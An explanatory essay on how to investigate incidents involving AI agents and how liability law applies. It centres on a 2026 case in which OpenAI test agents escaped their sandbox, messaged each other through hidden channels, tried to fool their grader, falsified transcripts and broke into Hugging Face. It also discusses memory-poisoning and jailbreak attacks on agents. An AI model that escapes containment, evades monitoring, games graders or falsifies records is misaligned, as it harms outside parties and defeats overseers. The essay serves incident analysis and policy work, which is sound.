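*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Investigators would trace an incident back through a chain of causes, as aviation accident investigators do. The paper also lists the records that would let them test each suspected cause.

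The best test of such methods so far is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running its own models as agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they escaped, broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. Nobody had asked them to, so this was a testing accident, not human misuse. But it still combined a model change with another attack route. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products normally have, and the agents got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behavior with the AI safety group Redwood Research and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

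### Keeping the versions and the records

The first step is to preserve the evidence. For the bookkeeping assistant, the activity logs should include the attacker's messages, the system prompt, the model's replies and every filter's decision. Ezell and colleagues also want incident reports to include the exact version of the model and settings such as the random seed. Developers should keep a log of what changed in each version. Without one, an investigator may not know which version to use as the baseline.

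Companies keep logs for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored neither. The two-year period may not cover a successful jailbreak, since the attack may have succeeded because nobody detected it.

Emergency repairs can destroy evidence too. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory, the JFrog program that supplied their software packages. OpenAI took the program offline but preserved its storage. Later that month, it reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and moved the research model's saved versions into restricted storage. Reinstalling a machine to remove an intruder also erases any record that exists only there, so responders should copy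 the disk first. Deleting the model would have been worse for the investigation, because nobody could have rerun the test with it.

### Building the timeline

OpenAI's timeline starts almost twelve weeks before the intrusion. These are some of the main entries:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes the first known file to Artifactory |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
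| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders find that agents control Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
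| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

The entries before July 8 show that people had several chances to intervene. A timeline that began on that date would omit them and make the software flaw look decisive. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An internal team had noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around May 26, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The decision to let the test continue on June 27 therefore belongs on the list of possible causes, just as the missing joint test does in the bookkeeping case.

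The timeline also shows how the two companies realized they were investigating the same event. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside service. Records that two parties kept separately are much harder to dispute than one party's account of its own actions. The bookkeeping investigator should likewise compare the service's logs with records from the victim's computer.

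### Listing the contributing factors

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They use this term only to describe behavior and don't assume that an AI thinks like a person.

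| | Hugging Face incident | Bookkeeping theft |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Missing filters, a simpler system prompt, training that rewarded persistence | The invoice fine-tune |
| Contextual factors | Tasks that no model had solved, flaws in Artifactory, passwords exposed online | The jailbreak, accounts open to anyone |
| Cognitive errors | A wrong assumption about how the test was scored, a decision to leave the assigned task | Treating a disguised harmful request as acceptable |

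The wrong assumption in the table is easy to overlook. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had learned how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained each code. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the grader, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

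The entries in a list like this are hypotheses, and they overlap. Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who counted the assistant's mistake as a separate contributor to the theft would count the fine-tune and the jailbreak twice, which would distort any division of the harm among its causes.

Several changes can also combine to cause a problem without an attacker. When OpenAI investigated the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025, it suspected a combination of changes "which had looked beneficial individually". Ezell and colleagues cite this as evidence that even a developer may struggle to identify the cause.

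Two incidents with Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, illustrate the difference between one factor and two. In May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, without needing any particular input from users. xAI attributed Grok's extremist posts in July 2025 to two factors together, a change to software upstream of the language model and existing user posts that influenced its replies. Testing that explanation would require running both the old and the new software on both extremist and ordinary posts. If Grok misbehaved only when the new software met extremist posts, the explanation would hold up. If the old software did just as badly with those posts, the change would explain little.

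### Why logs are not enough

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show that an investigation that relies on logs can go badly wrong. They built a system in which three AI agents write business reports using a shared memory. An attacker adds a document that looks like company policy and that instructs the agents to include private customer identifiers. The agents follow it, and the filters the researchers tested mostly found nothing wrong.

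The researchers tested three existing methods for tracing a failure to its source from its log, using 64 failures caused by such documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, which is no better than chance. The third classified all 64 as ambiguous. A company that believed the first result would retrain the model and leave the document in place, so the failures would recur.

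The 64 out of 64 is not an error rate for investigations in general, because every case had the same cause and a method that always gave memory as the answer would have scored perfectly. The methods were also designed to find which agent failed and at which step, and even for ordinary failures, the best accuracy their developers reported was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The researchers' more general result is a proof that a model with bad training and a clean memory could produce exactly the same log as a sound model with a poisoned memory, in which case reading the log more carefully can't separate the two causes.

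Rerunning the system can help identify what caused the harm. Ahad and colleagues removed one memory entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and checked whether the harm stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where the harm could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the three cases it missed, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because medical vocabulary in earlier outputs had become a second cause of the same behavior.

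A model's written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. In 59 of 65 cases, an agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. *Model Incrimination* recommends forming hypotheses from the reasoning, which may not be faithful, and then testing them by changing the agent's environment. Testing is needed partly because, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, closer study of alarming behavior has mostly found benign explanations.

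### Replaying with one factor removed

To replay an incident, the investigator first restores the version that was running, repeats the event many times without changes, and checks that the harm recurs. If it doesn't, removing a factor can't show whether that factor contributed. If it does, the investigator removes one factor, puts it back, and removes the next. If no single removal makes a difference, the investigator removes factors in pairs, in case each can substitute for the other.

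For the bookkeeping theft, replaying the attacker's exact text can give a better estimate than the success rates for jailbreak attacks in general. Suppose the text produces a working program in 160 of 200 reruns on the fine-tuned version, but only 4 of 200 on the original. The estimated probability that this theft needed the fine-tune is then (80 − 2) / 80, or about 98%, compared with 88% from the general rates. If a different text worked 80% of the time on the fine-tuned version and 60% on the original, the probability would be 25%.

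Exact replays are possible only under strict conditions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents, requires fixed model weights, fixed seeds and requests run one at a time, because processing several requests together can change how the arithmetic is rounded and therefore the output. When a company hosts the model and the investigator doesn't control these details, repeated runs can give only a statistical answer.

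OpenAI unintentionally ran an experiment of this kind when it rebuilt Artifactory on July 6, blocking the flaw that agents had used to gain control and removing the login they all shared. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But by July 8 agents were on the internet again and had found a new way to leave each other messages, by naming folders. The earlier flaw and the shared login were therefore not essential for agents to reach the internet or communicate after the rebuild.

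OpenAI made several repairs at once, and the research model had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, so this was not a clean experiment. Still, it suggests that investigators should not define the factor they remove too narrowly. Each flaw the agents used helped cause the intrusion, but if they would soon have found another, removing just one is the wrong test of how much the software mattered. A better replay would give the agents no shared software. OpenAI removed Artifactory from that part of its research systems only after the intrusion.

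### What OpenAI's figures show

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the harness (its word for scaffolding) and system prompt used in its products could lower this rate by a factor of more than 100 compared with the simpler prompts it uses when testing research models.

This is good evidence that the model's surroundings strongly affected its behavior, and that the weights alone don't explain the incident. It can't show which part of the surroundings mattered, because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together. Each row below, with invented rates, would produce the same hundredfold drop:

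| Explanation | Neither | Harness only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt matters | 40% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Either one is enough | 40% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| It takes both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Each cuts the rate tenfold | 40% | 4% | 4% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's comparison fills in only the "neither" and "both" columns. The other two matter to anyone choosing a repair, because a laboratory that copied OpenAI's prompt but not its harness would be almost as safe as OpenAI's products under the first explanation, but no safer than before under the third. Testing the prompt alone and the harness alone would show which explanation is right.

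The figure has other weaknesses. OpenAI says that the rate "can" fall this far, calls the experiments preliminary, and gives the ratio without the underlying rates. It also describes the harness as belonging to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its programming tool, in another.

Cutting each agent's chance of success a hundredfold also doesn't make an incident a hundred times less likely. Suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of compromising infrastructure, so about 200 succeed. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the expected number is 2, and there is still an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. One agent's success can then help the rest. In July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them for all the others.

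OpenAI adds that its usual filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is probably true, but the test consists of hacking tasks, so it could not have run with the filters on. A more useful baseline is the same test with the filters off and no path to the internet.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI expanded that system in response to this incident, so this result may overstate how well the system would detect other incidents. On June 27, an alert reached the responders, but they let the test continue, so a replay of the incident would have to include how people respond to the alert.

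ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by the group's size gives 93/198 = 0.47 for the unsolved tasks and 7/700 = 0.01 for the others, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others.

That is a very strong association, and it fits OpenAI's explanation that agents who couldn't solve their task looked for another way. But the share of agents with an unsolved task who joined in was probably far below 93%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 used the board. If there were at least 20,000 and OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,400 agents had an unsolved task, so at most about 27% of those agents took part.

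The figure also doesn't show that removing the 198 tasks would have prevented the intrusion. An agent with an impossible task keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so the effect of difficulty is mixed with the effect of extra time. Giving some agents unsolved tasks with little time, and others solvable tasks with a lot of time, would separate the two effects. A replay without the unsolved tasks would show whether the remaining agents still started a message board. They might, since 7% of the tasks discussed were ones that some model had solved.

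### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for three visits totaling six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

METR and OpenAI differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. The difference affects the fix, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would remove the motive OpenAI describes but not the one METR describes. Telling the agents how the test was scored might have removed much of the motive in METR's account.

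The two reports don't fully confirm each other. OpenAI drew on METR's work, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it. METR looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of the incident, or its planned repairs. Readers can learn what the agents did from an investigation with those limits, but not much about why OpenAI trained a model that behaved this way or why nobody stopped it sooner.

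OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because it relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for three people to read, though it says the agents are often unreliable. A reader objected on LessWrong that one of these models had taken part in the incident, and that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity. The reader also doubted that they could run any ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes one component to see what changes.

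METR had asked for broader access a month earlier, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on July 28. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablations that remove parts of the training data.

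Such ablations would help to explain why a behavior became more common during training, which the harness experiment can't do. OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts. The rewards may have caused the increase, but so may the model's growing capability. Retraining the model without the rewarded episodes would help to separate the two explanations.

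The main objection to a full investigation is the time and money it takes. METR accepts that one could take weeks or months, and repeating even part of a large training run is expensive. One repeat might not be enough, since the random seed alone can change the result. A company could reasonably start by varying the harness and the prompt, which requires no retraining, and save training ablations for the most serious incidents.

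### Records and scores that someone can manipulate

All of these methods assume that the records are genuine. In July, agents were trying to falsify their records to fool the grader. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been falsified in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator would still need to know which copy is reliable. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI behavior as critical security infrastructure.

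Du and Chen measured how false records affect who is blamed. Their system requires every agent to sign its messages and stores them so that later changes can be detected. It then uses replays to calculate Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. When the researchers added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The forgeries did not affect the results when signatures were used.

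Signatures don't stop someone from manipulating the event itself. In 600 simulated incidents, a dishonest insider raised an innocent party's causal score to the maximum of 1 every time without forging anything. The insider caused harm only if the innocent party had sent a certain message. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the message passed the but-for test.

An attacker could use the same trick to frame the invoice firm, by checking which version the service was running and attacking only if it was the firm's fine-tuned version. Removing the fine-tune would then prevent the theft, even if the jailbreak worked equally well on the original. To detect this, the investigator has to replay the attacker's text on both versions, instead of asking only whether the attack would have gone ahead without the fine-tune.

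Du and Chen's defense is to report causal involvement and fault separately. A party is at fault only if its own signed record shows that it broke a duty defined in advance, and by that standard the innocent party was never at fault in the 600 incidents. The weakness of this method is that its findings depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases. If nobody had written down that the firm must test known jailbreaks, the firm would not be at fault under this method.

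They also gave language models 300 simulated accidents with no culprit and asked them to find one. The models named somebody in every run, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should include some cases with no culprit to check whether it can report that there is none.

These experiments were simulations in which the researchers knew the right answer. Their method also assumes that agents communicate through recorded channels and that nobody steals a signing key. The agents at OpenAI broke both assumptions by communicating through folder names and obtaining a key that let them create administrator logins.

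### Stating what remains unknown

A search that finds nothing is informative only if the report says where the investigators looked. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the incidents again had a combination of causes. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

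Open questions about the Hugging Face incident include how much the harness, the prompt, and the research model's training each contributed, and what would have happened without the unsolved tasks. METR also couldn't explain why many agents stopped early on July 12. The findings should list each question with the experiment or record that could answer it, so that readers don't mistake an untested factor for one that made no difference.

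An investigator can sometimes calculate how much certainty is lost when a record is missing. Suppose the bookkeeping service knows that one misuse attempt in ten used the jailbreak but has lost the log of the attack that led to the theft. If the log had shown the jailbreak, the probability that the theft needed the fine-tune would be 88%. If it had shown a plain request, the probability would be zero, because the fine-tune made no difference to plain requests. Without the log, the investigator can only average over the 50 successes expected in 1,000 attempts. Of those, 36 needed the fine-tune, which gives a probability of 72%. If the service doesn't know how common the jailbreak was either, the investigator can only report a range from zero to 88%.

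## Applying statutes and regulations

If the invoice fine-tune contributed to 360 of 410 thefts, what anyone owes still depends on whom the law covers, how large the harm must be, and whether the attacker's choice to steal affects liability. The new American statutes on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess, publish and report risks, so a victim who wants compensation usually has to rely on older law about carelessness and defective products. The European Union has just updated its law on defective products for software.

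### What California's SB 53 excludes

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

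- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

The act doesn't cover the bookkeeping thefts, regardless of that clause, because they cost only $410,000 in total and a human attacker directed them. The firm also isn't a frontier developer. Under the codified definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model. A small fine-tune of a very large model therefore doesn't make the firm a frontier developer, even though fine-tuning counts toward the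 model's total.

To test the clause, suppose that the original developer did the invoice fine-tune itself, on a frontier model, and that the assistant can act as an agent. An attacker pastes in the jailbreak with one instruction. The assistant then writes the program, spreads it without further supervision, and causes $2 billion in damage. (A court might still decide that the attacker's instruction was meaningful human intervention.)

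The developer might first have trouble with the words "other software". A jailbreak is text a person types, so it's a stretch to call it software. The clause fits better when the second attack route is a hacking tool, another model or a flaw in another program. The poor fit may not matter much, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The clause also concerns the whole model, not the latest change to it. The developer therefore couldn't rely on the clause by showing that the fine-tune was harmless alone, or even that it made no difference. A court would have to judge the model's contribution, which was writing the program.

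The act doesn't define "materially". In California injury cases, judges commonly tell juries that a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and a court could borrow that standard. A model that raises an attack's success rate from zero to 41% would easily meet it. If the attacker also had a free model that succeeds 35% of the time, the first model added only 6 percentage points, and whether it meets the standard depends on which baseline the court chooses. If the attacker ran programs from both models at once and either program alone was enough, both developers would be excused under a but-for reading of "materially", but neither would be under a NESS reading.

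The most sensible reading is that the clause protects a developer whose model was only incidentally involved, as when an attacker uses the assistant to correct the spelling in a ransom note while a separate program does the damage. It should not protect the developer of a model that is harmless alone but essential in combination. Claude 3 Opus was such a model in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, and calling its contribution immaterial would defeat the purpose of a definition based on contributing to harm.

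The vagueness is more serious because a developer has to interpret the clause before any disaster, when it decides which risks to assess. If it assumes that its model won't materially contribute to attacks involving other tools, it may never run the joint test that could prove it wrong.

A separate exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. This is a marginal-risk baseline written into law. A developer can cite a textbook or a website but not a competitor's model, so developers can't excuse the same dangerous output by citing one another. In the bookkeeping example, the developer couldn't rely on the free model, but might be able to rely on a nearly identical password-stealing program on a public website.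 The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply if an agent ran the program itself.

SB 53 covers modified models but leaves much of the judgment to the developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, and a large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or combine with other software. A careful developer would therefore include other people's fine-tuning in its risk assessment, since weakened refusals are a well-known result of fine-tuning.

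### New York and the federal bill

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It had a rule about attackers that California's law lacks. As summarized by Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would count as the result of a developer's activities only if three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
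- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct

This statutory test resembled the superseding-cause doctrine. The bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the test could have affected whether a release was legal.

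The word "probable" would have been hard to apply, because the same misuse is improbable or nearly certain depending on whether a court considers one attempt or a year of them. A single jailbreak attempt succeeds 5% of the time on the original version and 41% of the time on the fine-tuned version, so success is improbable in both cases. But if attackers make 100 independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success is over 99% even on the original. The other two conditions are easier to apply. The fine-tune accounts for 36 of the 41 percentage points, and a few hundred test attempts would have exposed the weakness. The bill would not have covered the invoice firm anyway, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

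On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily amended version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck's later comparison shows that the amended version dropped the test for intervening human actors and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including both exclusions. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under the act.

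Dropping the test removed developers' argument that an attacker's choice was not a probable result of the release, but the attacker's role can still matter. Under the definition New York borrowed, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a case may fall outside the law if the attacker directs every step. By contrast, help with a biological weapon counts even if a human directs everything.

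The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July 2026, would bring much of this into federal law. It contains the same two exclusions in almost the same words, so the meaning of "materially" would be uncertain there too. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons the state laws cover, so a sufficiently destructive program could count as a weapon even if a human directed the attack. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Unlike the exclusion for public information, this phrase has no exception for other AI models. A developer could therefore argue that help from a free competing model is publicly available, which would bring back the moving baseline that the exclusion avoids.

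The bill also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. The duty therefore arises when the developer lets others change the model, and the invoice firm's own change creates no new duty for anyone. The definition is somewhat circular, since a developer can't tell whether a change is substantial without knowing whether it requires a new assessment. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write clearer criteria.

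### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. A firm that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether it has become a provider itself.

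Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for the computing power used in the change is one-third of that used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is one-third of a fixed amount, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

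The invoice firm falls far below the threshold. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and the firm fine-tuned all the model's weights on 10 million tokens of invoices. Each token takes roughly as much computing power in fine-tuning as in the original training, so the firm would have needed about 5 trillion tokens of invoices to reach one-third, or 500,000 times as many as it used.

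Computing power is easy to measure, and the threshold spares thousands of small firms from duties they couldn't realistically carry out. But the threshold is a poor guide to the risk in this example, where a tiny training run made a jailbreak eight times as successful. A regulator could argue that the threshold is only indicative and that the underlying standard includes changes in systemic risk. That argument would apply only to the most capable models, and would be hard to make for an assistant that gives out password-stealing programs.

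If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider of the model it released, and nobody becomes the provider of the modified model. Even above the threshold, a modifier has duties only for its own modification, such as updating the existing documentation to cover its new training data.

The act has different rules for finished systems. Someone who substantially modifies a "high-risk" system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties for it. Sorting invoices isn't a high-risk use. If the firm had retrained the assistant to decide which customers should get a loan, it would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system, even if that training run had been smaller and hadn't affected the model's refusals.

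Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes a model's behavioral limits and risks as well as using its existing abilities. The proposed framework would base responsibility on control, judge foreseeability by an objective standard, and require modifiers to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang thinks the AI Act's rules on substantial modification are a first step in this direction. They are only a small step in the invoice firm's case. A duty to disclose and keep records would have been much more useful there than a computing threshold, because the bookkeeping service would have learned that nobody had tried a jailbreak on the new version.

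### Defective products and third parties

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to addressing a weakness that an attacker exploits, and unlike the AI Act, it provides for compensating victims. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

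Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is treated as its manufacturer. Under Article 4, product safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial if they set a threshold. If they don't, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk.

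The invoice fine-tune meets the condition about risk because it raises the jailbreak's success rate from 5% to 41%. The other condition depends partly on the original developer's risk assessment. If the developer foresaw in it that people would fine-tune the model for office work, the firm can argue that its modification was not substantial. If the assessment didn't mention fine-tuning, the firm is more likely to count as a manufacturer. This seems backward, because a developer that considered fine-tuning keeps more of the responsibility than one that ignored it. A court could reduce the problem by also finding the original model defective, because the directive takes account of a product's reasonably foreseeable use.

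A modifier has a defense under Article 11 if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product its modification did not affect. This works for a car with new seats and faulty brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can alter behavior unrelated to the new task. The modifier would do better to show that the attacker's exact text worked just as often on the original model.

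Even without a substantial modification, the firm may be liable as a component manufacturer, together with the service, if the fine-tuned model is a component of the bookkeeping assistant and made it defective. Victims could then claim the full amount from either. The directive lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer won't seek to recover compensation from it. Such a contract could protect a firm of this size from claims by the service, but not from claims by victims.

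Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party's act also helped cause the damage, although the manufacturer may seek repayment from that person under national law. The directive's introductory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but its application to software was disputed. So if the fine-tuned assistant is defective, the firm can't reduce what it owes by pointing to the attacker's crime.

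The victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A 5% success rate for one jailbreak might not be a defect, because no model refuses everything, but a 41% rate for an attack that was already circulating is much harder to defend. If the firm doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm rebuts the presumption. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Missing logs and deleted weights would therefore hurt the firm's case more than the victim's.

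Still, the directive probably wouldn't help most of the bookkeeping customers. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. A customer who lost $1,000 through a stolen password would need another legal basis, such as a negligence claim under national law. If the program had also destroyed the customer's family photographs, the directive could cover the cost of restoring them.

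### Two model bills on liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two draft laws for American states. Both would hold the original developer responsible for most of what others do to its model, but they treat whoever modifies the model very differently.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier AI model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could avoid liability only by proving that someone else made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The alteration must have materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must be "the proximate cause" of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify, nor would any modification that the developer knew or should have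 known its release would enable.

The invoice fine-tune is very routine, so the original developer would remain the manufacturer even though its own version blocked the jailbreak 95% of the time. Under the phrase "should have known", a developer gains nothing by leaving fine-tuning out of its risk assessment, which avoids the EU's perverse incentive. But the requirement that the alteration be *the* proximate cause is a problem whenever a harm needs two factors. A developer would have to show that the change, rather than the attacker or the original model, was the legally decisive cause.

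Keeping the original developer liable wouldn't release the firm. The bill covers "distributors", including businesses that fine-tune a model for resale, and makes everyone in the supply chain jointly and severally liable for harm that their conduct proximately caused. The firm might also count as a frontier developer, which the bill defines as someone who used more than about 10²⁶ operations in training *or* who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. The firm controls its own version, so if that version is capable enough to count as a frontier model, the firm is arguably a manufacturer too.

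A defendant who paid a victim could recover money from the others according to their "proportionate causal contribution". Courts would consider each party's contribution to the harm and the defect, its access to information about the model, and how close its actions were to the harm. The bill has no formula for setting the shares. If only the original developer and the firm shared the $410,000, and the baseline was no model at all, the Shapley value would assign $230,000 to the developer and $180,000 to the firm. A court could lower the firm's share because it had poor access to information about the original safeguards, or raise it because the firm failed to run an available test.

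The most useful part of the bill is its list of factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective. The factors include whether safeguards were reasonably robust against both jailbreaks and the removal of safety training through fine-tuning, and whether anyone retested the model after fine-tuning. A court following that list would come close to requiring the joint test that the firm skipped. The bill would also require developers to keep test results and activity logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

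The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers only disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage within a year. It would impose strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model was defective. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of the release.

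This bill's definition of a frontier developer joins its two conditions with "and" instead of "or", so the invoice firm would qualify only if it had done the enormous training run itself. It didn't, and the bill explicitly exempts downstream developers like it. If the fine-tuned version contributed to a catastrophe, the original developer would be liable under the bill, although victims could still sue the firm for carelessness under other laws. It is unclear how much protection the five-year limit offers, because another provision, which has no time limit, makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, including the developer of the base model.

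The case for strict liability is that the original developer knows most about the model, profits from it, and can better afford insurance than a small modifier. According to the draft's findings, developers also use contracts to pass liability to customers who have limited ability to test the model. Strict liability would also spare victims the hardest parts of a trial, because nobody would have to work out what a competent developer would have done.

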